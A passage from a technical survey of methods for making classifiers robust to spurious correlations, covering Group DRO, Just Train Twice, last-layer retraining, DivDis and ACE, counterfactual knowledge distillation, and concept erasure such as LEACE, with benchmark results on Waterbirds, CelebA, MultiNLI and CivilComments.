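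The group labels don't have to be exact. In another CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced the gender label with a lipstick label and added four irrelevant attributes, which produced 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent with the correct groups and 37.8 percent for ordinary training with the same penalty.

Whether Group DRO is worth its extra complexity depends on the data. These are the worst-group accuracies that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found after tuning every method in the same way:

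| Method | Group labels on training data | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Reweighting by class | No | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling by group | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
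| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |

Group DRO has the highest average, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2 percent and Group DRO 81.3. Only about 7 percent of the sentence pairs in MultiNLI contain one of the negation words that serve as the cue, so a classifier needs other features for most of the data. Subsampling discards more than 95 percent of the pairs to remove a correlation that affects few of them, whereas Group DRO can penalise use of the cue while still training on all the pairs. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues offer roughly this explanation.

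Their comparison also shows that group labels matter most in the validation set. All the figures above come from settings chosen by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 10.4 points for subsampling by group, to about 68 percent, and 14.9 points for Group DRO, to about 66 percent. Both are below the 73.5 percent that ordinary training averages with group-labelled validation data. A developer who can label groups in only the training or validation set should therefore choose the validation set.

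### Just Train Twice

Annotating every training example is expensive if, for instance, somebody has to record each identity mentioned in hundreds of thousands of online comments. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the errors of a first network as a stand-in for group labels. Networks tend to learn an easy cue early, so a network that has trained only briefly should get many of the conflicting examples wrong. The method has three steps:

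1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a small number of passes through the data.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on a dataset that contains each of these examples λ times and every other example once.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6 percent with ordinary training to 86.7 percent, and on CelebA it rose from 47.2 to 81.1 percent. Group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 91.4 percent on Waterbirds and 88.9 percent on CelebA.

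The first network's errors only loosely match the conflicting groups. On Waterbirds, they included 87.5 percent of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19 percent of all the errors. Based on the group figures that Liu and colleagues report, about 27 percent of the errors were landbirds on water and 53 percent were waterbirds on water, where the background points to the right label. This is probably because waterbirds make up only 23 percent of the training images, so the first network tends to predict "landbird". The method therefore balances the classes as well as the backgrounds, and both seem to help. Worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7 percent when the researchers removed the waterbirds on water from the error set. The mix of groups mattered more than the particular images, since accuracy barely changed, at 86.0 percent, when they instead swapped every example in the set for a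 random one from the same group.

The method fails when the first network's errors are uninformative. A network trained too briefly misclassifies examples of every kind, while one trained too long has memorised the examples that conflict with the cue and makes no errors on them. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 passes worked well, and accuracy dropped outside that range. Errors can also have causes other than the cue. In MultiNLI, the worst group made up 2.2 percent of the errors and 1.0 percent of the training data, so the errors did little to identify it, and the gain over ordinary training was less than 5 points. Wrong labels would also be a problem, since a network that has learned the right rule will "misclassify" those examples and the second network will then train on them λ times.

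Choosing the number of passes and λ requires group labels on a validation set. When Liu and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7 to 62.5 percent, lower than with ordinary training. The labelled set can be small. Worst-group accuracy was 86.9 percent with 119 validation images, but it fell to 76.0 percent with half as many.

The later comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues casts doubt on how much the second round of training adds. With the same amount of tuning, ordinary training averaged 73.5 percent on the four benchmarks, Just Train Twice 74.1, and reweighting by class, which needs no first network, 76.2. Just Train Twice was level with ordinary training on Waterbirds and clearly beat it only on CivilComments. Much of its original advantage thus seems to have come from comparison with a poorly tuned baseline.

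### Deep feature reweighting

All the methods so far train the whole network on rebalanced data. Deep feature reweighting, from Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps the network that ordinary training produced and replaces only its last layer:

1. Train the network on all the training data in the ordinary way, ignoring groups.
2. Discard the last layer, and compute the representation h for a smaller set of held-out examples with group labels.
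3. Subsample the held-out set so that all groups are equally large, and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from h.
4. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. The result is the new last layer.

Because there may be fewer held-out examples than entries in h, the regression uses a penalty that pushes most of its weights to exactly zero. The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. Most of the computing time goes to the representations, which are computed only once. After that, fitting a new last layer on 1.2 million images took minutes on one graphics processor.

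| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the cue helps, so they are expected to drop somewhat when the classifier uses the cue less. The worst-group results are close to those published for Group DRO, which needs a group label on every training example.

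This comparison favours deep feature reweighting because the method trains on the validation set, while most of the other methods use that set only to choose settings. The balanced Waterbirds validation set of about 1,200 images contains more than 100 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that a developer who has such data should use them to improve the classifier as well as to tune it. That is sensible, but the benchmark result is then partly due to the extra conflicting examples.

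Retraining the last layer on the original training data works less well, even with the groups balanced, which fits the account of memorisation. If the network has memorised its training images, it already separates their classes for reasons that don't carry over to new images. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) avoids this problem by training the network on one part of the training data and retraining the last layer on the other. Nguyen reports results that compare well with those of Group DRO and Just Train Twice, including when only the validation set has group labels. Kirichenko and colleagues also describe a 2023 follow-up by Qiu and others, which retrains the last layer on randomly withheld training examples and gives more weight to those with a high loss, so the retraining itself needs no group-balanced set.

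### What the last layer explains

Retraining the last layer can only help if the representation already contains the intended feature. Worst-group accuracy after retraining is therefore also a measure of the representation. Izmailov and colleagues used it in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* to find out what Group DRO improves. They trained networks with ordinary training, reweighting and Group DRO, and then gave them all new last layers fitted to balanced held-out data. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

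| Training method | Original last layer | Retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO with early stopping | 90.6% | 90% |

Group DRO was almost 22 points ahead of ordinary training with the original last layers and about one point behind with the new ones. Across the six datasets in the study, none of the group-robustness methods beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after retraining. The best Group DRO networks evidently had nearly optimal last layers already, since retraining improved them only on satellite images, where the held-out images were more recent than the training images and so helped with the change over time.

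The regularisation that Group DRO needs seems to act mainly on the last layer too. After last-layer retraining, networks originally trained with and without early stopping did about equally well. Of the networks compared on CelebA, the one trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining and the highest afterwards.

This suggests that ordinary training had given the network the intended feature but weighted it badly. Other results support this conclusion. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's class scores are approximately the sum of one score for the bird and another for the background. If the two contributions add up, new weights can reduce one and keep the other. Retraining the last layer leaves the background in the representation, and Izmailov and colleagues could still decode it with a worst-group accuracy of about 91 percent.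 Retraining therefore reduces reliance on the cue, but it is not enough for a developer who must guarantee that nobody can recover it.

### How far the conclusion holds

Results on Waterbirds are weak evidence of what a network learns from biased data, because the standard ResNet-50 in these experiments starts from weights pretrained on ImageNet, which has many photographs of birds. When Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a last layer to the balanced held-out images, without first training the network on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.2 percent. It rose to 92.9 percent when they first trained the whole network on Waterbirds. For the larger ConvNeXt-L, pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, the figures were 94.0 and 94.3 percent. Most of the features the retrained last layer used were already in the network before ordinary training on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues advise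 against using Waterbirds as the main measure of feature learning.

The same ResNet-50 trained from random weights was not competitive on Waterbirds or the satellite images, even with a retrained last layer. On CelebA, with its 162,770 training images, the gap between random and pretrained starting weights was much smaller, which suggests that a large enough dataset can partly replace pretraining. For the pretrained networks, training on the task's own data did improve the representation on CelebA, the satellite images and the chest X-rays, so the general finding doesn't depend on Waterbirds alone.

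The clearest evidence without pretraining comes from images in which Kirichenko and colleagues paired an easy digit with a harder object. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 percent of the training images, logistic regression on the representation recovered the object almost as well as a network trained without the digit. The network therefore learned the intended feature even when only 1 percent of the images conflicted with the digit. When the digit matched the label in every image, the result depended on how difficult the object was, and was weaker for cars and trucks. However, these images are simple, and the object always determines the label.

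Retraining the last layer often brought little improvement on chest X-rays. In the version of the task that Izmailov and colleagues used, the network has to detect a collapsed lung, and most of the positive images also show a chest drain, which is a treatment for it. The researchers take the small improvement to mean that the original last layer already weighted the features correctly. Another possible explanation is that the representation lacks some of the signs of a collapsed lung that a doctor would use, and we can't tell which is right from the worst-group score after retraining. More accurate networks did not reliably have better retrained scores on this dataset, although they did on the three other image datasets.

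Retraining the last layer also has a limited effect on a network's reliance on texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on images that Geirhos and colleagues had given the textures of paintings. The share of the network's answers that followed shape rather than texture rose from 21.4 to 34.0 percent, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 76.0 to 65.1 percent. Training the entire network on the painting-textured images had raised the share to 81.4 percent. Retraining the last layer therefore produced only about a fifth of that increase, and the rest required the earlier layers to compute different features.

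Retraining the last layer can also work poorly when there are few conflicting examples. The last layer of a ResNet-50 takes 2,048 inputs, so with ten examples per group, many different weightings fit the balanced set perfectly, and some of them still use the cue. The published results used a Waterbirds validation set with over 100 examples in each group. Delzer and Bender's comparison, with 8 training examples in each conflicting group, is a much harder test of all these methods.

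The main experiments with these methods date from 2019 to 2022 and mostly used networks such as ResNet-50 and BERT, which are small by current standards. In a 2026 theoretical analysis by LaBonte and Muthukumar, the intended feature stays suppressed when conflicting examples become rare enough, so retraining the last layer may not recover it. When conflicting examples make up a constant share of the data, their preliminary evidence suggests that separate neurons eventually learn the intended rule, and new last-layer weights could favour those neurons. Their proof covers a two-layer network without pretraining, so it doesn't give a safe number of conflicting examples for a real dataset. A developer can check a particular network by retraining its last layer on balanced data and measuring worst-group accuracy on further held-out examples. If accuracy stays low despite plenty of balanced data,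 the representation probably needs to change.

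## Training when the cue and the label never come apart

Rebalancing needs at least a few conflicting examples, and some datasets have none. The early COVID-19 detectors were trained on such data, with positive and negative X-rays from separate collections. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) deliberately builds such a dataset from restaurant reviews, keeping only positive reviews that mention the ambiance and negative reviews that don't. A model trained on the 4,038 examples learns to predict "positive" when a review mentions ambiance.

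### Why the labelled data cannot decide

Removing the conflicting examples from Waterbirds, and balancing the classes for simplicity, leaves two of the four groups empty.

| Group | Share of labelled data | Answer from the bird | Answer from the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 50% | Waterbird | Waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | 0% | Waterbird | Landbird |
| Landbird on water | 0% | Landbird | Waterbird |
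| Landbird on land | 50% | Landbird | Landbird |

The two rules give different answers only in the empty groups. Both classify every labelled image correctly, so they have the same loss, and neither a million more images of the same kind nor a validation set from the same source would distinguish them. The biases described earlier determine which rule the classifier learns, and they usually favour the background.

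Group DRO cannot change this, because the background rule already brings the loss on both remaining groups to zero. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) tested ordinary training, Group DRO and Just Train Twice on versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI without conflicting examples. In some settings, worst-group accuracy was below chance.

Information about which feature is intended therefore has to come from outside the labelled examples. With a language model, a developer can name the intended feature in an instruction. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes using what a model learned in pretraining. It assumes that the spurious factor is more unexpected than the task, given that pretraining, and so produces larger gradients during fine-tuning. This looks doubtful for a cue like water, which probably accompanied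 waterbirds in the pretraining data too. Two other sources are unlabelled images that break the usual pairing of bird and background, and artificial images made to break it.

### Training heads to disagree

Unlabelled images are often easy to get, since a classifier in use receives them all the time. They can show that more than one rule fits the labelled images, though not which rule is right. Lee and colleagues use them in DivDis, a method that trains one network with several last layers, or heads, on a shared representation. Every head must fit the labelled images, and the heads must also give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled ones.

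The measure of dependence is the mutual information between the answers a and b of two heads:

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Suppose that the four groups are equally common among the unlabelled images. If both heads use the background, they always agree, and I is 1 bit. If one uses the bird and the other the background, all four pairs of answers are equally common and I is 0. Training minimises

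Σ (labelled loss of each head) + λ₁ Σ (I for each pair of heads) + λ₂ Σ (penalty on each head's class shares).

The last term stops a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled image. Lee and colleagues train the heads to be independent rather than to disagree as much as possible, because a second head could disagree on every image by using the same feature as the first and reversing its answers.

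The developer then chooses a head. DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads' predictions differ, and a person labels the top few. With two heads and two classes, exactly one head is right about any image on which they disagree. If the bird head is right on 90 percent of those images, choosing the head that matches one label selects the bird head 90 percent of the time, and choosing the head that matches most of three independently drawn labels selects it 97 percent of the time. The developer can also compare the heads' attribution maps on a labelled image, which needs no new labels but works only if the cue has a visible location.

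Asking for labels on the examples a single network is least certain about would work less well. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) argues that a network that has learned the cue can be confidently wrong on examples where the cue and the label conflict, so selecting examples by uncertainty can miss them.

On Waterbirds without conflicting training examples, DivDis reached 82.4 percent worst-group accuracy. An ensemble of two independently trained networks reached 34.8 percent, and using labels to choose the better of the two raised this only to 36.0 percent. The gain therefore depended on training the heads to differ. On the pairs of digits and vehicles that Shah and colleagues used, DivDis exceeded 75 percent accuracy, while other methods did no better than guessing.

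Lee and colleagues also report that DivDis with 4 labelled target images beat ordinary training and deep feature reweighting with 128. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since only DivDis also trained on the unlabelled images. Those images also suited the method unusually well, because they came from the balanced Waterbirds validation set, where the bird and the background are exactly as independent as the method assumes.

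DivDis is a less obvious choice when the training data includes examples where the cue and the label disagree. On the ordinary version of CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 percent. Just Train Twice reached 81.1 percent when tuned with group labels and 40.6 percent when tuned without them.

### Concept extrapolation

The company Aligned AI has worked on the same problem under the name *concept extrapolation*. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a game-playing agent that receives no new reward information in the new environment.

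The main recent result for classifiers, from Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, concerns the *mix rate*, the share of unlabelled examples on which the intended feature and the cue disagree. At a mix rate of 10 percent, with balanced classes, the pair of heads the developer wants has a mutual information of 0.53 bits. DivDis penalises this pair, and the heads can lower the penalty by disagreeing on images where the bird and the background match. An older method, D-BAT, rewards disagreement on every unlabelled image, so it suits only a mix rate of 100 percent.

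ACE needs only a lower bound on the mix rate. It trains two heads on the labelled data as usual and, for each batch of unlabelled images, does the following:

1. Compute the probability that the first head answers "landbird" and the second "waterbird", and the probability of the reverse.
2. For each of these two kinds of disagreement, select the k images where it is most probable. With 64 images and a lower bound of 10 percent, split evenly, k is 3.
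3. Train both heads to give those conflicting answers more confidently, and leave the other unlabelled images out of the loss.

The bound starts at zero and rises during training. If it stays at or below the true mix rate, a pair of heads that has learned the bird and the background perfectly incurs no penalty. Training may still not find that pair, because other pairs of rules may also have zero loss.

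Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with complete correlation, at mix rates from 10 to 100 percent. ACE with a bound of 10 percent did best at a mix rate of 10 percent. ACE with a bound of 50 percent did best at mix rates of 50 percent and above, but did poorly at lower rates. DivDis had its best results at mix rates near 50 percent. The researchers used test labels to match heads to features, so these results show whether a good head exists, but not how to find it.

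Daniels and colleagues also tested the methods on the ordinary Waterbirds data, which contain examples where the cue and the label conflict. Worst-group accuracy was 51.1 percent with ordinary training, 67.7 percent with DivDis, 53.9 percent with ACE at a bound of 10 percent, and 70.9 percent with ACE at a bound of 50 percent. ACE's accuracy was therefore 17 points lower with the worse bound. Lee and colleagues had reported 81.0 percent for DivDis on the same benchmark without tuning on group labels. DivDis may have scored lower here partly because Daniels and colleagues kept settings from their experiments with complete correlation.

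Researchers disagree about how to choose such settings. Lee and colleagues found on Waterbirds that accuracy on held-out labelled data predicted worst-group accuracy well. Daniels and colleagues object that under complete correlation a network can score perfectly on such data by using the cue alone. In their experiments, the labelled validation loss of DivDis was uncorrelated with its test error. They add the loss on unlabelled validation data, which tracked test error almost perfectly for ACE. They suggest raising the bound until this combined loss increases sharply, but they chose the threshold for a sharp increase knowing the true mix rate and the test results.

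In another test, a classifier learned from cases where the measurements of an outcome were trustworthy, then had to tell real successes from cases where someone had tampered with the measurements. ACE came within one percentage point of the best specialised method on one dataset. On the other, it clearly beat the simple baselines but trailed the specialised method. About 10 percent of the apparent successes were fake, which suited the researchers' bound of 10 percent.

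### What the benchmark builders already know

Aligned AI had earlier released HappyFaces, a set of photographs with a word written across each face. In the labelled images, the word is always "HAPPY" on smiling faces and "SAD" on the others. The unlabelled images contain all four combinations of expression and word, and a method must produce one classifier for the expression and one for the word. The announcement, *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*, reports a score of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10 percent for the company's own method. The baseline is high, because two classifiers that both detect the word already average 0.75.

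In the forum discussion below it, one commenter argued that this is a clustering problem. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled images into four clusters, use the labels to identify two of them, and build the two classifiers by assigning the other two clusters to the classes in each possible way. The commenter added that if clustering fails, more than two classifiers may be needed. This is a serious objection to using the benchmark as evidence about real data, because HappyFaces has exactly two features by construction, as do the datasets on which Daniels and colleagues trained two heads. In a collection of X-rays, the scanner, marker and patient position may all match the label, and one head could learn the scanner and the other the marker, with neither using the lungs. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness, that heads may learn to disagree about features irrelevant to the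 task.

Another commenter asked what would stop someone from cropping each photograph and training one classifier on the face and one on the text. The reply was that this would be cheating, because it uses the builder's knowledge of the features. The first commenter answered that a customer buying a safety product would want it to include such knowledge. Aligned AI agreed that engineers should use what they know, and described the benchmark as a toy model of monitoring after deployment, when features separate in ways the engineers did not expect. The commenter's point holds for training, where a developer who can name the cue and crop it out should probably try that first.

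Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, also recreated the tank legend with a real classifier. They fine-tuned an image classifier on photographs of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. On less biased photographs, it classified by brightness. Their algorithm used unlabelled images to find a second classifier, and the two photographs on which the classifiers disagreed most were enough to show which one detected tanks. The post doesn't describe the algorithm or give accuracy figures, so it illustrates the idea without testing it.

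### Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation

Disagreement-based training cannot separate two features that also match in every unlabelled image. The developer then has to make images in which they differ. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, do this with a counterfactual explainer, the kind of program that an auditor can use to discover cues. It works as follows:

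1. Take a training image and choose a class other than its label.
2. Let the explainer change the image as little as possible until the classifier assigns it to the chosen class.
3. Show the original and the edited image to a teacher, usually a person who knows the subject, who judges whether the class has really changed.
4. If it has, label the edited image with the new class. If it hasn't, keep the original label.
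5. Add the edited images to the training data, retrain the classifier, and repeat.

Suppose a classifier relies on water to identify waterbirds. Given an image of a waterbird on a lake, the explainer can change the classifier's answer to "landbird" by replacing the lake with forest and leaving the bird unchanged. The teacher labels the edited image "waterbird", and it is added to the training data, which previously had no waterbirds on land. The teacher only has to recognise birds and need not have suspected that the classifier was using the background.

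The change in step 2 is slightly larger than the smallest one that changes the classifier's prediction. Retraining on an image at the boundary between the classes would barely move that boundary, so the 2023 version continues until the classifier gives the new class a probability of 0.8. That version adds both kinds of edited image listed above to the training set. The 2025 version's pseudocode adds only the images whose true class did not change, although its text describes adding both kinds.

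The method began with a toxicology task, counting two types of follicle in rat ovaries. Experts distinguish them by their layers of cells, but one type is also usually larger. Attribution maps showed that the network was not using the layers as expected, but not what it used instead. In the counterfactuals, the follicles became bigger or smaller, which suggested that the network was using size.

Ordinary validation accuracy doesn't indicate when to stop, so the method uses *feedback accuracy*, the share of counterfactuals made from validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. This measure can only detect cues that the explainer alters.

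*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method still works when the conflicting groups are empty, based on tests with 1,000 images of the synthetic squares and 1,000 of the watermarked faces. DivDis and ACE can also handle this setting if they have suitable unlabelled data, although the paper says no existing method can. In the comparison by Delzer and Bender, who also worked on the 2025 paper, the counterexample method was the only correction method that needed no group labels.

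The method depends on how accurate the teacher's answers are. On the squares, the classifier was reduced to guessing when the teacher answered at random, and it clearly improved when the teacher was human. Most of the 2025 experiments instead used an "oracle", a second network trained on additional data without the correlation. The 2023 paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic, because a developer who had such data should train the classifier on them directly. The results therefore show how well the method works with plentiful and nearly perfect feedback. A human expert might have to judge thousands of pairs, and tissue samples are far harder to judge than the squares.

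The method depends just as much on the explainer, which must produce realistic images and change the cue without changing the intended feature. If it turns a waterbird on water into a landbird on land, the teacher will accept the change and the empty groups will stay empty. Bender and colleagues chose their explainer partly because it avoids such swaps. On a version of the Camelyon17 tissue images that kept a few conflicting examples, it raised the average of the four group accuracies from 55.3 to 78.7 percent. Three other explainers gave no improvement, with averages between 48.4 and 55.3 percent. Complete correlation probably makes the explainer's task harder still, because an image generator trained only on waterbirds on water and landbirds on land has no examples of the combinations it must produce. It may need training on other data.

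For text, a language model can write the counterfactuals, as *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) proposes for sentence pairs. The paper argues they are needed because a network that saw only the second sentence of each pair still classified 61.6 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. A language model can produce combinations of sentence and label that the training set lacks, but someone still has to check the labels, because Ravuru and Srivastava found that even edits that pass an automatic check can change the correct label.

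## Erasing the cue from the representation

Retraining the last layer on balanced data makes the classifier rely less on the background, but the background can still be decoded from the representation. *Concept erasure* edits the representation so that probes of a specified class can no longer recover a chosen property from it. If that class includes every function the rest of the network could compute, the classifier can't use the property either. Fitting the edit requires examples labeled with the cue, but most methods don't need those labels when the classifier is in use.

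### Training against an adversary

One way to remove the cue is to train the network against an *adversary*, a second classifier that tries to read the cue from the representation. Let h(x) be the representation, f the part of the network after it, g the adversary, and yᵢ and cᵢ the label and the cue of example i. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the network fixed and train g to predict the cue, by minimising the average of ℓ(g(h(xᵢ)), cᵢ).
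2. Hold g fixed and adjust h and f to minimise the average of ℓ(f(h(xᵢ)), yᵢ) − ℓ(g(h(xᵢ)), cᵢ).

Because of the minus sign, the network's loss falls when the adversary's loss rises. If g ends up no better than guessing, the cue may be gone, or h may still contain it in a form that this g can't decode. Suppose one entry of h is +1 for water and −1 for land, and g predicts the cue from that entry. The network can raise g's loss by swapping the two values, which makes g wrong every time but leaves the cue as easy to decode as before. The adversary's next update will correct for the swap, but training isn't guaranteed to remove the cue.

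Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested the method on text in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) report in *LEACE* that new adversaries could often still recover the attribute after its supposed removal. Such recovery shows that the removal was incomplete, but Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) point out in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that it doesn't show that the classifier used the attribute.

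*Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023) places linear adversaries at several layers instead of only at the last representation. The adversaries are trained on a separate *concept dataset*, a collection of examples with and without the cue, so the training images need no group labels. If the cue is a striped background behind handwritten digits, the concept dataset can consist of letters with and without stripes. At each chosen layer, a logistic regression with weights v is trained to detect the cue, and the network's loss includes a penalty proportional to ‖v‖², since these weights should be small if the layer holds little information about the cue. Klochkov and colleagues call this choice of penalty purely heuristic. They normalise the activations first because the network could otherwise shrink v by scaling them up.

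In tests by Klochkov and colleagues, the choice of layers for the adversaries made a large difference. The training images had stripes whose angle indicated the digit, and the test images had no stripes. With an adversary at the last representation only, two small networks reached up to 98 percent accuracy. A third, whose middle layers were much wider than its later ones, reached 84 percent, and adding an adversary at its widest layer raised that to about 98 percent. The researchers suspect that the cue gets entangled with useful features when a network compresses a wide layer into a narrow one, so they recommend placing adversaries just before that compression.

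Results on the usual benchmarks were mixed. Worst-group accuracy was 83.9 percent on CelebA, compared with 79.7 percent for well-tuned ordinary training, but 68.2 percent on Waterbirds, compared with 85.5. Klochkov and colleagues suggest that their method removes high-level features more easily than low-level ones, which are deeply embedded in the representation. Their results on digits fit this, since accuracy was 96.5 percent when the cue was stripes and 57.4 percent when it was colour. However, random wrong labels limit accuracy on the coloured digits to about 75 percent, and the result for colour varied widely between training runs.

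### Removing directions from a trained network

Linear erasure leaves the trained network alone and edits its representations afterwards. *Iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, first trains a linear probe for the cue. If the probe has weights w, the method replaces every representation h with

h − (w · h / w · w) w,

which removes the component along w. The probe now gives the same answer for every input. A new probe may still find the cue in other directions, so the method trains one, removes its direction too, and continues until new probes fail.

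This can take many rounds. The *LEACE* paper describes an attempt to erase 18 parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from BERT's representations. After twenty rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a probe could still predict the part of speech better than always guessing the most common one. The paper's own method needed to remove only 17 dimensions, which it finds in a single calculation.

That calculation relies on a theorem that a constant guess at the cue has as low a loss as any linear probe if and only if all classes of the cue have the same mean representation. For Waterbirds, the mean representation of all images with water would have to equal that of all images with land. Equivalently, every entry of the representation must have zero covariance with the cue.

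The first half of the proof assumes that the class means are equal. A linear probe's average score over a class equals its score at the class mean. For a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy used in logistic regression, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average score, so replacing every example with its class mean cannot raise the probe's loss. Because the means are equal, this replacement turns the data into a single point, where any probe gives a constant answer, so no probe can do better than the best constant. The second half assumes that a constant guess is the best linear probe under cross-entropy. The gradient of the loss with respect to the probe's weights must then be zero at that guess, which is only possible if the class means are equal.

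The theorem covers loss but not accuracy. Suppose a representation has one entry, which is 2 for a third of water images and −1 for the rest, and −2 for a third of land images and 1 for the rest. The mean is 0 for both, so logistic regression learns nothing. But the rule "land if the entry is positive" is right two thirds of the time. An auditor who wants to rule out every linear threshold therefore needs to measure accuracy as well.

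### LEACE

Many edits make the class means equal, and setting every representation to zero is one of them. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit that changes the representations least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new. It is the best among all edits that multiply the representation by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector. With x standing for the representation, the formula is

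r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]).

The parts are easiest to follow from right to left:

- x − E[x] is the difference between this representation and the mean over all examples.
- W is the *whitening* matrix, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. It rescales the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated.
- P is an orthogonal projection. It keeps only the directions in which the whitened data covary with the cue, which is one direction for a cue with two values and at most k − 1 for a cue with k values.
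- W⁺ undoes the whitening (it is the pseudoinverse of W, which also works if some directions have no variance).

The result is the part of x that carries linear information about the cue, and LEACE subtracts it.

Suppose the representation has two dimensions, and its mean is (1, 1) for water and (−1, −1) for land. Water and land are equally common, so the overall mean is (0, 0). Suppose also that the covariance matrix over all the data is diag(4, 2), so the two entries have variances 4 and 2 and are uncorrelated. If we code water as +1 and land as −1, the covariance of the representation with the cue is (1, 1).

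The whitening matrix is W = diag(1/2, 1/√2), which turns the direction (1, 1) into (0.5, 0.71). P projects onto that direction, and W⁺ = diag(2, √2) turns it back into (1, 1). Multiplying the three matrices gives

r(x) = x − (x₁/3 + 2x₂/3) (1, 1).

This moves both class means to (0, 0), as the theorem requires. The edit shifts each of the two entries by x₁/3 + 2x₂/3, so the mean squared edit is 2 × (4/9 + 8/9) = 8/3, or about 2.67. Projecting out the direction (1, 1), as earlier linear methods would, also makes the means equal, but it shifts each entry by x₁/2 + x₂/2, so the mean squared edit is 2 × (4/4 + 2/4) = 3.

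The saving comes from how LEACE estimates the cue. Water and land differ by the same amount in both entries, but x₁ varies twice as much, so x₂ indicates the cue more reliably and gets twice the weight. LEACE thus uses both vectors from the auditing section. The weights of the best linear probe determine how far each point moves, and the difference between the class means determines the direction.

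A smaller edit helps only if the later layers are not retrained. In this example, LEACE's output is (x₁ − x₂)(2/3, −1/3) and the plain projection's output is (x₁ − x₂)(1/2, −1/2). Both outputs carry the value of x₁ − x₂ and no other information, so a new last layer trained without a penalty on its weights could compute the same scores from either.

The main test on a classifier in the *LEACE* paper used short biographies, with profession as the label and gender as the cue. After LEACE, logistic regression on BERT's representations could identify gender no better than guessing, and accuracy on professions fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The researchers also measured the gap between how often the classifier was correct for women and for men in the same profession. Summarised over all professions, this gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the profession classifier on the erased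 representations, its accuracy rose to 78.1 percent, but the gap went back up to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. A new last layer can still treat women and men in one profession differently, because equal mean representations over all women and all men don't imply equal means among nurses or among surgeons.

Erasing a cue from one layer also doesn't stop later layers from reconstructing it non-linearly. *Concept scrubbing* applies LEACE at every layer. The developer has to fit the edits in order from the first layer, because each edit changes what the later layers receive. Scrubbing part-of-speech information from the language model LLaMA 7B raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions instead left it at 0.69. An earlier linear method that makes larger edits raised the loss to 3.24. Anyone who erases a property to measure how much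 a network relies on it will therefore overestimate the reliance if the edit also removes other features.

### Erasing a cue that predicts the label

A more basic problem with erasure is that unintended cues are correlated with the label. Most Waterbirds images with water also show a waterbird, so the average representations of water and land images differ in bird features as well as background features. Making the two averages equal therefore removes some information about the bird.

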